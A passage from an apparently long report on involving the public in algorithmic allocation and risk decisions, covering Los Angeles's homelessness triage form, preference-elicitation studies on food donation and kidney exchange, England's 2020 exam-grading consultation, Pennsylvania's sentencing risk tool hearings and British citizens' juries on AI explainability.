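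That advice is hard to follow. About 12% of the people assessed received supportive housing within two years, which is more than the number flagged, so the remaining flats would have to go to people in the range where the form is less fair. Black clients made up 45% of those with 17 or more points but 51% of the people who had received supportive housing, so other factors in the old process had evidently offset some of the questionnaire's bias. An agency that relied strictly on the new score could therefore house a smaller share of black clients than before.

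The cut-off also gives detention a larger role than its five points suggest. All the other questions together offer at most 21 points, two of which are for people interested in housing for those with HIV or AIDS. Someone who has not been in custody in the past six months needs nearly all of these points to reach 17, while someone who has been in custody needs 12.

The project stressed that the form ranks people by vulnerability and does not match them to a type of housing. Someone with a high score may do well with temporary rent assistance, while someone with a lower score may need a flat with intensive support. Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased vulnerability score would not generally produce equal results across racial groups, because it does not measure how much housing helps each person. The project's separate matching model, which the 13 Los Angeles policymakers discussed, is designed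 to estimate this benefit.

No triage questionnaire can increase the supply of housing, either. Rice told Carroll that Los Angeles houses around 25,000 people a year, about a third of the number still sleeping on its streets.

Ranking people without a vulnerability questionnaire also has problems. Seattle and the surrounding county stopped using the VI-SPDAT for ranking in October 2020. They then ranked people by their medical risk from COVID-19, and since April 2023 they have ranked them mainly by how long they say they have been homeless. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the local homelessness authority (KCRHA), lists a lack of equity and the reliance on self-reports among the faults of ranking by time homeless.

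### What Los Angeles did with the form

Los Angeles reduced the role of the old score before it replaced the questionnaire. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) made the score of 8 an entry requirement for adults, which staff could waive after discussing a case. Among those who qualified, how long someone had been homeless or enrolled in a programme now counted. Applicants also needed an identity document and proof of their social security number on file, previously only a preference. For a new building with 50 flats, the guidance suggested inviting 100 people and processing applications in the order they arrived. These rules fill flats faster, but they favour people organised enough to have their papers ready, who may not be those in most danger.

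The old questionnaire stayed in use well after the researchers had finished. The city council had unanimously told LAHSA to produce a reform plan by April 2023, but The Markup reported in early 2024 that the plan had not appeared. It also reported that LAHSA had stopped requiring a score for temporary housing and said it was working on how to introduce the new form. According to Johnston and colleagues, LAHSA took over matching people to supportive housing in July 2024, a job previously done by staff in the region's eight districts.

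By then, elected officials had become impatient for another reason. In a July motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), they complained that flats stood empty while people with higher scores waited for documents, even though people with lower scores were ready to move in. They asked whether recently lowering the threshold had helped. They also objected that LAHSA and an advisory council controlled the rules, leaving the city with no direct say over who got the flats it paid for. They requested a report on the project as a "new matching system", although the researchers had said it was not one. A committee took up these requests in a December report to the Los Angeles City Council (2025).

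The county eventually introduced the new form. Los Angeles County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a flyer from the county's homelessness department, invited staff to training sessions that April on a 19-question form that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults. The flyer says the form assesses vulnerability to adverse events, so the county kept the board's choice of target, along with the longer list of questions. It adds that the result can help connect a person to "the right type of housing". This again confuses ranking people by vulnerability with matching them to housing, unless staff combine the score with other information, as the researchers recommended. It is unclear what cut-off the county uses.

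Meanwhile, the organisations responsible for the form were changing. *Key LA city leaders call for shifting homelessness spending away from LAHSA* (Gerda, 2026) reports that a council committee wanted to move some city programmes out of LAHSA, a year after the county decided to withdraw its funding. LAist, a local news site, reports that LAHSA's budget was cut by 40% from $829 million the year before, and that the number of people living outdoors in the city rose by 7.9% between early 2025 and 2026. The researchers had urged Los Angeles to check regularly who gets housed under the new form, especially by race, but it does not appear to have published such a check.

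## Turning people's judgments into a numerical rule

The Los Angeles board chose what the new questionnaire should predict, but most of the points came from a statistical model fitted to past records. *Preference elicitation* instead derives the points from people's judgments. Participants judge a series of cases, and software finds a numerical rule that would lead to much the same judgments. An agency can then apply the rule to cases that none of the participants has seen.

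### From pairs of cases to a score

Someone must first choose the *features*, the facts about each case that the rule may use. Participants then compare pairs of cases that differ in these features and pick which case in each pair should have priority. Software fits a model to each person's choices, and a voting or averaging method combines the models into one rule.

Comparing pairs of cases is useful because people find it hard to state weights directly. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Many felt that weighing features best described their own reasoning, but they could only rank the features by importance, not give exact weights.

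Most models assume that a person gives each case a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and usually picks the case with the higher score. Let A_j and B_j be the values of feature j for cases A and B, and let β_j be the person's weight on that feature. In the common logistic version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_j (A_j − B_j))).

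The software finds the weights that make the person's answers most likely. Suppose one participant's answers about housing produce a weight of 0.5 for every 10 points of risk and 0.25 for every year of waiting. Applicant A's risk is 30 points higher than B's, but B has waited four years longer. A's score is higher by 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the model predicts a 62% chance that this participant will choose A. The weights also imply that a year of waiting counts as much as five points of risk. Few people would state this trade-off unprompted, and some would want to change it once they saw it.

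### An algorithm for a food charity

One of the most complete trials of this approach took place at a charity, not a state service. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff known as dispatchers chose where each donation went, and on a busy day each handled more than 100. They often chose the most convenient option, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

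The charity wanted to reduce this work and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for the volunteers, who can quit at any time. A charity therefore needs its stakeholders' agreement, while a benefits office can run without its claimants' agreement because they have nowhere else to go.

The researchers built 23 models, for three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six people from donor organisations. All but one participant were white. Nobody took part as someone who eats the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people seldom know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers planned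 to include them later.

The features came from earlier interviews with stakeholders: travel time; the size of the recipient organisation; poverty, income and access to food in the area it serves; how recently and how often it had received donations; and the type of food. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might infer clients' race, gender or age from them and give biased answers.

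Each participant judged 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a model to these judgments, using a normal distribution instead of the logistic one, which usually makes little difference. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each feature. The researchers then tested the fitted model and the written rule on each participant's answers to 50 new pairs, and went through the cases where their answers differed from each other or from the participant's.

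Of the 15 people who completed this process, 10 chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose the rule they had written. One of the five kept his rule even though it matched 76% of his new answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case choices. If he is right, models should not be judged by how accurately they predict those choices.

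The method also affected which values people expressed. When one staff member judged pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave a lot of weight to travel time, but the rule she wrote herself favoured poor areas. She eventually chose the fitted model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Both sets of answers were sincere, so an agency that uses only one method influences which values it finds.

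### Counting the votes

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a *Borda count* combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with seven points, against six for A and two for C.

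| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters: A > B > C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters: B > C > A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Three of the five voters put A first and the other two rank it last. Nobody ranks B last, and B wins by 7 points to 6. People who think a majority should get its first choice will consider this result a mistake. It will appeal more to people who worry about the majority imposing its views on a minority. Choosing the voting rule is a moral decision that somebody has to make before anyone votes.

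Whoever decides which options are eligible can also change the winner. If C drops out, a first place is worth one point and A beats B by 3 to 2, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

Another moral choice is how many votes each group should have. All but one participant thought this should depend on people's roles. The average of their proposals gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three staff members, so each had about 15% of the vote, compared with 3% for each person from a recipient organisation. In the example above, giving the first three voters one and a half votes each would make A the winner, by 9 to 8.5.

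Participants favoured the staff because staff run the operation and know most about it, but that expertise does not determine how much poverty should count. If a benefits system used the same shares, the department would have almost half the votes on how to treat its own claimants.

A dispatcher, not the algorithm, makes the final decision. They see the 12 organisations with the most points, along with how each stakeholder group ranked them on average, and pick one.

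### Effects on who gets the food

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its first choices with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations that went to the half of organisations receiving least | about 5% | about 20% |
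| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations much more evenly than dispatchers did and sent somewhat more of them to poor areas, without lengthening the drives. The simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as opening hours, and it compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice, not with a formula developers had written by themselves. Random choice spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement in evenness may come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that participation made the algorithm better.

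The evidence of what the charity learned from the process is more direct. Staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. Participants generally came to trust the algorithm and the charity more, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, which seems reasonable.

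### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a *kidney exchange*, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used the public's judgments to break such ties, in experiments they ran in 2016 and 2017.

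They first asked 100 people online which facts about patients a policy morally should and should not use. Age, behaviour that affects health, and general health were the most popular, though age was probably chosen more often because the question gave it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk a little or a lot before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94% of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer won 6%.

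Here the researchers fitted one model to everybody's answers, giving each patient i a score p_i such that

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

The top patient's score was 1, and the score of the runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, was 0.24. Under the model, these scores mean that 81% of people would be expected to choose the top patient. They do not mean that saving that patient is four times as important, because those people might all consider it a close decision. The survey also included no choices between saving one patient and saving two others, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between solutions with the same number of transplants.

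In simulations covering five years, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the most favoured patients found one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect was on patient–donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. In such a pair, a tie-break could decide whether a 70-year-old got a transplant.

The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order. This makes errors in the weights less worrying for breaking ties, but not for a system in which a high score on one feature can outweigh a low score on another.

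The researchers presented the work as a demonstration and did not recommend using their weights. They argued that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used survey data from Duke University to address the differences between people's preferences, which a single set of scores hides.

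### Asking about policies instead of people

An agency can also ask people to compare whole policies. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this, designed with housing in Los Angeles in mind. Policymakers there could choose between two policies but found it very hard to describe all their preferences. Each policy has scores for features such as fairness and efficiency, and the method needs only about ten questions.

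Ten answers are too few to fix the weights precisely. The method therefore keeps every set of weights that is compatible with the answers, allowing for some inconsistency, and recommends a policy that does well even if the least favourable of these weights is the true one. Suppose three policies have these scores out of 10:

| Policy | Equity | People who leave homelessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 |
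| Q | 3 | 9 |
| M | 7 | 7 |

A policymaker who prefers P to Q must put at least half the weight on equity. P is worth 6 if equity gets exactly half the weight and 9 if it gets all of it, while M is worth 7 either way. A cautious system would recommend M, because its guaranteed value is 7 and P's is only 6. A system could instead minimise *regret*, which is how far a choice might fall short of the best one. M could fall short by two points and P by only one, so this system would recommend P. The same answer can therefore lead to different policies depending on the criterion, and the policymaker may never learn that somebody chose it.

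The software picks the questions that would most improve the recommendation even if the answers were the least helpful ones possible. Vayanos and colleagues tested this on simulated respondents, using a scale on which 0 is the best value that can be guaranteed before asking any questions and 1 is the value with full knowledge of the person's preferences. Ten questions chosen this way reached 0.91, compared with 0.54 for ten random ones, and most of the benefit came from the first four or five. The simulated respondents' preferences had the form that the method assumes, and real policymakers' preferences may not fit it as well.

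The aim was to match housing policy to the values of the officials in charge. Writing those values down would make them easier to challenge, and the same questions could also be put to people who have been homeless. Unless that happens, the method makes the existing decision-makers more consistent without giving anyone else a say.

### When people change their answers

Researchers using these methods usually question people once and assume that they would give the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and some pairs appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order.

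In the larger of the two studies, 52 participants completed enough questions. On three easy pairs, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time or more. On three contested pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, which is considerable because even someone answering at random could not score above 50%. Only five of the 52 never varied their answers.

On the contested pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so carelessness is probably not the main reason their answers varied. Their answers varied most when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for preference elicitation, because close cases reveal the most about how someone trades one feature against another.

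The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This small difference makes people look less consistent than they are. Models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from having just 60 answers per session. The models used to compare different people had more data because they were fitted to all of each person's sessions.

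*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation in a larger group of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers compared 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with 153 people for whom neither was. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A rule built from such models will therefore represent people with settled views better than people who are torn.

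Some participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have been working out what they believed, in which case an agency should use the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too. Developers can adjust for these effects, for example by giving recent answers more weight or allowing for random errors, but they first have to know which explanation applies.

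Combining many people's answers solves part of the problem if the variations in their answers are random. Suppose 60 of 100 people really prefer patient A, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. A survey would still produce a majority for A about 97% of the time. If only 53 prefer A, the chance falls to about 68%. Combining answers helps less when a few people hold much of the vote, as the three staff members did at the food charity, and it doesn't correct for tiredness that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

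### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

A simple weighted sum gives each additional child or year of waiting the same weight. Half of the 20 people in the kidney interviews used thresholds or other rules that such a sum cannot express. One cared whether a patient had children, but not how many. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others gave weight to a patient's children only if the children were young.

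A developer can add a feature for having any children, but first has to know that it matters. Interviews or open questions before the survey can reveal this and let people explain why a feature matters to them. Two people may both give a heavy drinker lower priority, one because the new kidney might fail and the other because they blame the patient. The same weight would represent both judgments, although an agency might accept only the first reason.

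Four of the 20 interviewees also changed their minds during the interview about something they had said, and six were unsure of their judgments. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model should reflect how a person reasons as well as what they choose.

One defense of simple models is that they often predict well. At the food charity, weighted sums predicted participants' choices better than neural networks or decision trees and were easier to explain. More flexible models need more data, and few people will judge thousands of pairs. A current language model might learn more from a person's stated reasons than GPT-2, the 2019 model used in the 2025 study. But people may choose differently tomorrow than they did today, and an agency that could predict this perfectly would still have to decide which choice to follow.

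Lee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing participants their models and letting them write a different rule. This gives people a chance to notice that a model has learned something they reject. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rule that size should not count.

### When no answer is acceptable

Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi raised a more basic objection in their 2020 paper *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* Using school assignment as an example, they argued that satisfying people's preferences about scarce places can hold back progress towards justice. Parents in San Francisco could rank the existing schools, but they couldn't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby.

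A housing survey that asks people to choose between two applicants also forces a choice on someone who believes both should get a flat. The software then records that choice as a view about who deserves priority. An agency could claim that its rule reflects the community's values, although this person wanted more housing above all. The consultation should cover the shortage too, even though somebody still has to decide who gets the one flat available tonight.

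A partial remedy is to let people decline to choose. The method for Los Angeles lets people answer "indifferent" and infers that they value the two policies similarly. Boerstler and colleagues suggest using models of indecision more widely. In a simple version, a person chooses only if the two scores differ by more than some threshold. The participant in the earlier housing example, for whom the scores differed by 0.5, would decline if their threshold was 1.

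People may be undecided about a pair of applicants because they think the two claims are equal, want more information, or object to the question. If most are undecided because they think the claims are equal, an agency could reasonably hold a lottery between the two applicants, but the other reasons don't support one. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves care who gets the kidney. A survey could offer a separate answer for each reason, including one for people who reject both options, and report how many chose that answer alongside the fitted weights.

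## Using public consultations, hearings and citizens' juries

The elicitation methods question people one at a time and use software to combine their answers. Governments usually rely on older methods. They invite written comments on a proposal, hold hearings, or occasionally bring a small cross-section of the public together for several days as a *citizens' jury*. England consulted in writing before it calculated exam grades by formula in 2020. Pennsylvania held repeated hearings on a risk score for sentencing, and two British juries considered how much accuracy to give up so that an AI system's decisions could be explained.

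### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. These exams included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and which largely determine university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to find another way to produce grades. For each subject, it asked schools to judge the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students.

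Teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, which they tend to overestimate. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that using teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A*, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual's method therefore kept the teachers' rankings but, for most classes, replaced their grades with a distribution based on the school's past results in the subject:

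P = C + r × (q − p).

P is the share of this year's class who will get a given grade or better, and C is the share who did so at the school in recent years. The term q − p adjusts for ability. It is the share expected from this year's students, given their earlier exam results, minus the share expected from their predecessors. This adjustment is multiplied by r, the fraction of the class whose earlier results are on record.

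Suppose 35% of a school's history students used to get a B or better, and this year's class of 20 has earlier results that justify adding five percentage points. The formula then allows 40% of the class, or eight students, a B or better. If it allows two of those eight an A, the grades might come out like this:

| Grade | Ranks of students given this grade by teachers | Ranks of students given this grade by the formula |
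|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| B | 5–12 | 3–8 |
| C | 13–18 | 9–16 |
| D | 19–20 | 17–20 |

Eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The student ranked third gets a B however good their work was, because the school's record allows only two As.

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual made an exception for them. If fewer than five students took a subject at a school, the teachers' grades stood. For groups of five to 15, the method combined the teachers' grades with the statistical ones and gave the teachers' less weight as the group grew. This was statistically sensible, but it let a student in a class of four keep a generous grade that a student in a class of 30 would lose. Private schools, which have more small classes, were more likely to benefit.

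### What Ofqual asked the public

Ofqual consulted on its approach from 15 to 29 April 2020, while it was still testing possible formulas, but the education secretary had already made one major choice. The consultation document, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), quotes his instruction to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". The agree-or-disagree questions were about how to reach this goal, and none asked whether it was the right one.

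The document made a serious case for relying on schools' records. It cited research suggesting that about half of teachers' grades would be accurate, a third too generous and a sixth too harsh. If Ofqual gave those grades more weight, students at schools that had graded honestly would lose out.

Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) reports 12,623 completed forms. Parents and carers sent 4,325 of them, teachers writing for themselves sent 3,849, and schools and colleges sent 1,073. Only 943 came from students in Year 11 or above, a group that included those awaiting A-level results. The table compares these students with all respondents.

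| Proposal | All respondents (agree / disagree) | Students in Year 11 or above (agree / disagree) |
|---|---|---|
| The general aims, such as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved | 89% / 5% | 83% / 9% |
| Relying mainly on the school's past results, given students' earlier attainment, as the fairest approach for all | 54% / 33% | 41% / 50% |
| No right for students to challenge their place in the ranking | 50% / 38% | 15% / 78% |
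| No appeals against the statistical model | 26% / 46% | 11% / 68% |

Ofqual went ahead with all four, with some changes. According to Ofqual's *Consultation decisions* (2020), the model would favour past results only where this made grades more accurate, which allowed for the small-class exception. Students would also be able to contest a school's refusal to appeal on their behalf over an administrative mistake.

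Ofqual kept its ban on appeals against the model itself, although far more people opposed the ban than supported it. It argued that it knew of no evidence a school could submit that would allow a fair comparison with other schools, and that an exception for one school would be unfair to students elsewhere. It agreed only to look into appeals from schools whose intake had changed significantly.

### Why majority support did not last

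Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' and about 2% were higher. About 68% of students had at least one lower grade, and about one in ten lost three or more grades in total across their subjects. After four days of protest, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades except where they were higher than the teachers'.

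The majority for using past results was small. Of those who answered the question, 54% agreed, but they made up only 46% of everyone who returned a form. Ofqual acknowledged that respondents were not necessarily representative of any group. It described the answers as broadly similar across groups, and readers could work out only from an appendix that the older students opposed the proposal. These students gave only 8% of the answers, so they could hardly have changed the total.

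The question was also about what would be fairest "for all students". Someone can think a rule is fairest overall and still reject a grade that depends on how strangers did in the same classroom two years earlier. Ofqual could point out that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teachers', which is respectable for a statistical model, but a difference of one grade can lose someone a university place.

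People answering in April had no results to examine, but some foresaw the problem. One teacher worried that able students would be "unfairly penalised due to poor performance of their predecessors". An exam board warned that a gap between teachers' grades and final results could lead to appeals, public criticism and a loss of confidence. The consultation was therefore quite good at finding objections, but counting how many people agreed did not show how serious those objections were.

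Ofqual advised disappointed students to sit exams in the autumn. But as one university had pointed out in its response, most courses start in September or early October, so a better grade would usually come too late for that year's place.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed what went wrong with the models used to award exam grades across the United Kingdom in 2020. Where regulators tested whether the public would accept their methods, they mainly asked about the process rather than its effects on individuals. Staff also looked at few individual results before publication. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models, and all four fell back on teachers' grades. A better questionnaire would probably not have been enough to save England's model.

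According to the review, a key cause of the anger was the belief that poorer students had lost out. The evidence for that belief is weaker than the protests suggested. Regulators found that gaps between groups had not widened from earlier years. After adjusting for school and subject, Noden and colleagues found no sign that poorer students were more likely to lose three or more grades. However, many people were complaining about being tied to a school's record, and adjusting for school removes much of that effect. A method can also preserve the average gap between rich and poor students and still be unfair to the best student a struggling school has had in years.

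The failure affected later policy. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to put "our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

### Pennsylvania's hearings on a sentencing score

The debate over a risk score in Pennsylvania lasted most of a decade, compared with two weeks for England's consultation. In 2010 the state legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes guidelines for judges, to adopt a risk assessment instrument. Lawmakers hoped to slow the growth of the prison population by finding other punishments for people who posed little danger, according to *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), a report by the public broadcaster WITF.

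The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk assessment* describes three ways a judge may use the instrument: to gauge the risk that someone will reoffend, to decide whether the case needs a fuller assessment or report, or to identify people suitable for an alternative sentence. These uses don't settle how much weight risk should have relative to what a defendant deserves.

State law (*42 Pa. C.S. § 2155*) requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to publish a proposal and then hold hearings between 30 and 60 days later. The law names organisations that must have a chance to testify, starting with the state's district attorneys. Members of the public could speak too, but the commission asked anyone who had not registered at least five business days ahead to bring 30 copies of their testimony, which is harder for someone just out of prison than for an advocacy group.

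According to its official notice (Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing (2018)), the commission planned three hearings in 2018 and expected to adopt the instrument on 14 June, but it did not keep to that date. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) describes more than two hours of testimony in Philadelphia that December, at one of five hearings on a revised version, which advocates also disliked.

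More hearings followed in August 2019 on another draft. WITF's *Almost 10 years in Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) shows Dean Beer, the chief public defender of Montgomery County, testifying against it. Philadelphia's mayor, Jim Kenney, feared that the tool would lead to too much imprisonment and supervision, especially of men and boys of colour. In testimony published in the City of Philadelphia's *Mayor submits testimony to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing* (2019), he asked the commission to set up oversight and evaluate the tool properly if it went ahead.

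The critics had some effect. The AI Now Institute (2019), which had commented on two drafts the year before, acknowledged that the commission had tried to address objections. During 2019 the commission studied three ways of handling gender and the effect of moving the cut-off for high risk. It also published an outside review by Carnegie Mellon University, with replies from its own staff. The commission adopted the final version by seven votes to two on 5 September 2019, nearly 15 months later than planned. That version mainly flags cases in which the judge should get more information, which is one of the mildest uses the law allowed.

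Opponents still objected, telling WITF that the formula relied on discriminatory data and could send more people to prison. A flag can matter even if it doesn't change a sentence, because a judge who orders a further report on someone already knows why the software flagged them.

Many opponents wanted no instrument at all, but the legislature had written that the commission "shall adopt" one. The ACLU of Pennsylvania says that thousands of people spoke out against using risk assessment at sentencing. Their testimony went to the commission, which could delay and soften the tool, but only lawmakers could repeal the requirement to have one. Seven Democratic senators tried to do so in the Pennsylvania Senate's *PA SB474* (2019), but the bill died after going to the judiciary committee.

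Unlike a single consultation, repeated hearings let people respond to what officials did with their earlier comments. But the people who keep coming back are mostly those who attend for work, such as defenders, prosecutors and campaigners. Prisoners could not attend, and neither could people a future offender might harm. The commission heard a lot of expert argument about both groups but probably much less from them directly.

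The instrument took effect on 1 July 2020 and was still in the Pennsylvania Code (*204 PA Code § 305.1*) in November 2024. The commission's web page lists 18 studies, reviews and replies about the instrument, none later than 2019. The commission does not appear to have published the kind of evaluation the mayor asked for, so it is unclear how often judges act on the flags, whether fewer low-risk people go to prison, or whether racial gaps have grown. England's failure was obvious within days because students could compare two grades, but a defendant in Pennsylvania never sees the sentence the judge would have given without the tool.

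### How a citizens' jury works

Written consultations and hearings mostly attract people who already have an opinion. A citizens' jury instead tries to find out what ordinary people would think if they had time to learn about a question. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation, developed the method in the 1970s.

Organisers of citizens' juries typically send invitations to random addresses. They then draw jurors from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The jurors hear expert witnesses, question them, discuss the issue in small groups with a neutral facilitator, and then vote or write recommendations.

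van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers advertised for volunteers, mostly on a job website, instead of writing to random addresses, and 451 people applied. They then chose jurors to match England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

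The jurors closely matched the population on most points, though 33% of them had degrees, compared with 27% of the population. Matching also cannot correct for everything that makes people volunteer.

Whoever picks the witnesses can easily steer a jury. To guard against this, three independent overseers checked the briefings, presentations and planned activities for bias towards either side. Some witnesses gave balanced accounts and others openly argued for a position. Both juries saw the same material and had the same facilitators, so the researchers could check whether a second group reached similar conclusions.

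### Accuracy or an explanation

The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding whether an offender should go to rehabilitation or face prosecution. For each, they chose between three hypothetical systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which facts mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

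| Preferred system (36 jurors) | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In health care, jurors reasoned that a correct diagnosis saves lives and that patients seldom ask how a doctor reached it. One compared getting a kidney with winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In criminal justice, jurors thought an explanation could help an offender change and would let people find and challenge bias. One cared less about accuracy in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, supports this juror's view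 of the data, since arrest records partly reflect how police work.

The witnesses may explain some of the contrast. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. A defendant might have strengthened the case for explanations further, though nobody can tell from these votes.

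Two juries of 18 can also disagree. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B. An agency that held only one jury could have got a clear mandate or none, depending on the city. The health care results are much safer to rely on, since both juries strongly preferred accuracy. The survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also found that, in general, people wanted explanations but put accuracy first.

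The researchers conclude that a universal right to an explanation may not serve people's interests, and that the rules should differ between fields. The jurors' votes support different rules for different fields, but they are weaker evidence against the right itself. Most patients may never want an explanation, but the few people the system misjudges may be unable to contest the decision without one. Some jurors raised this problem, asking who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. The jurors were also judging systems that had not yet made a mistake about them, like the people who supported Ofqual's approach in April.

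The choice was partly artificial, too. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the trade-off clear, and van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple, explainable model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. An agency should check whether that is true of its own system before it asks anyone to give up accuracy or explainability. A jury meeting now would also face the difficulty that a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any decision, and the explanation may not be the real reason.

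The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, helped fund the juries, which gave them a route to influence. Their findings informed guidance that the regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context and the effect on the people concerned when they explain AI decisions. But the jurors had no power over the guidance or any AI system. If the regulator had ignored them, no large group of disappointed students would have drawn attention to it.

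### Showing people results before they count

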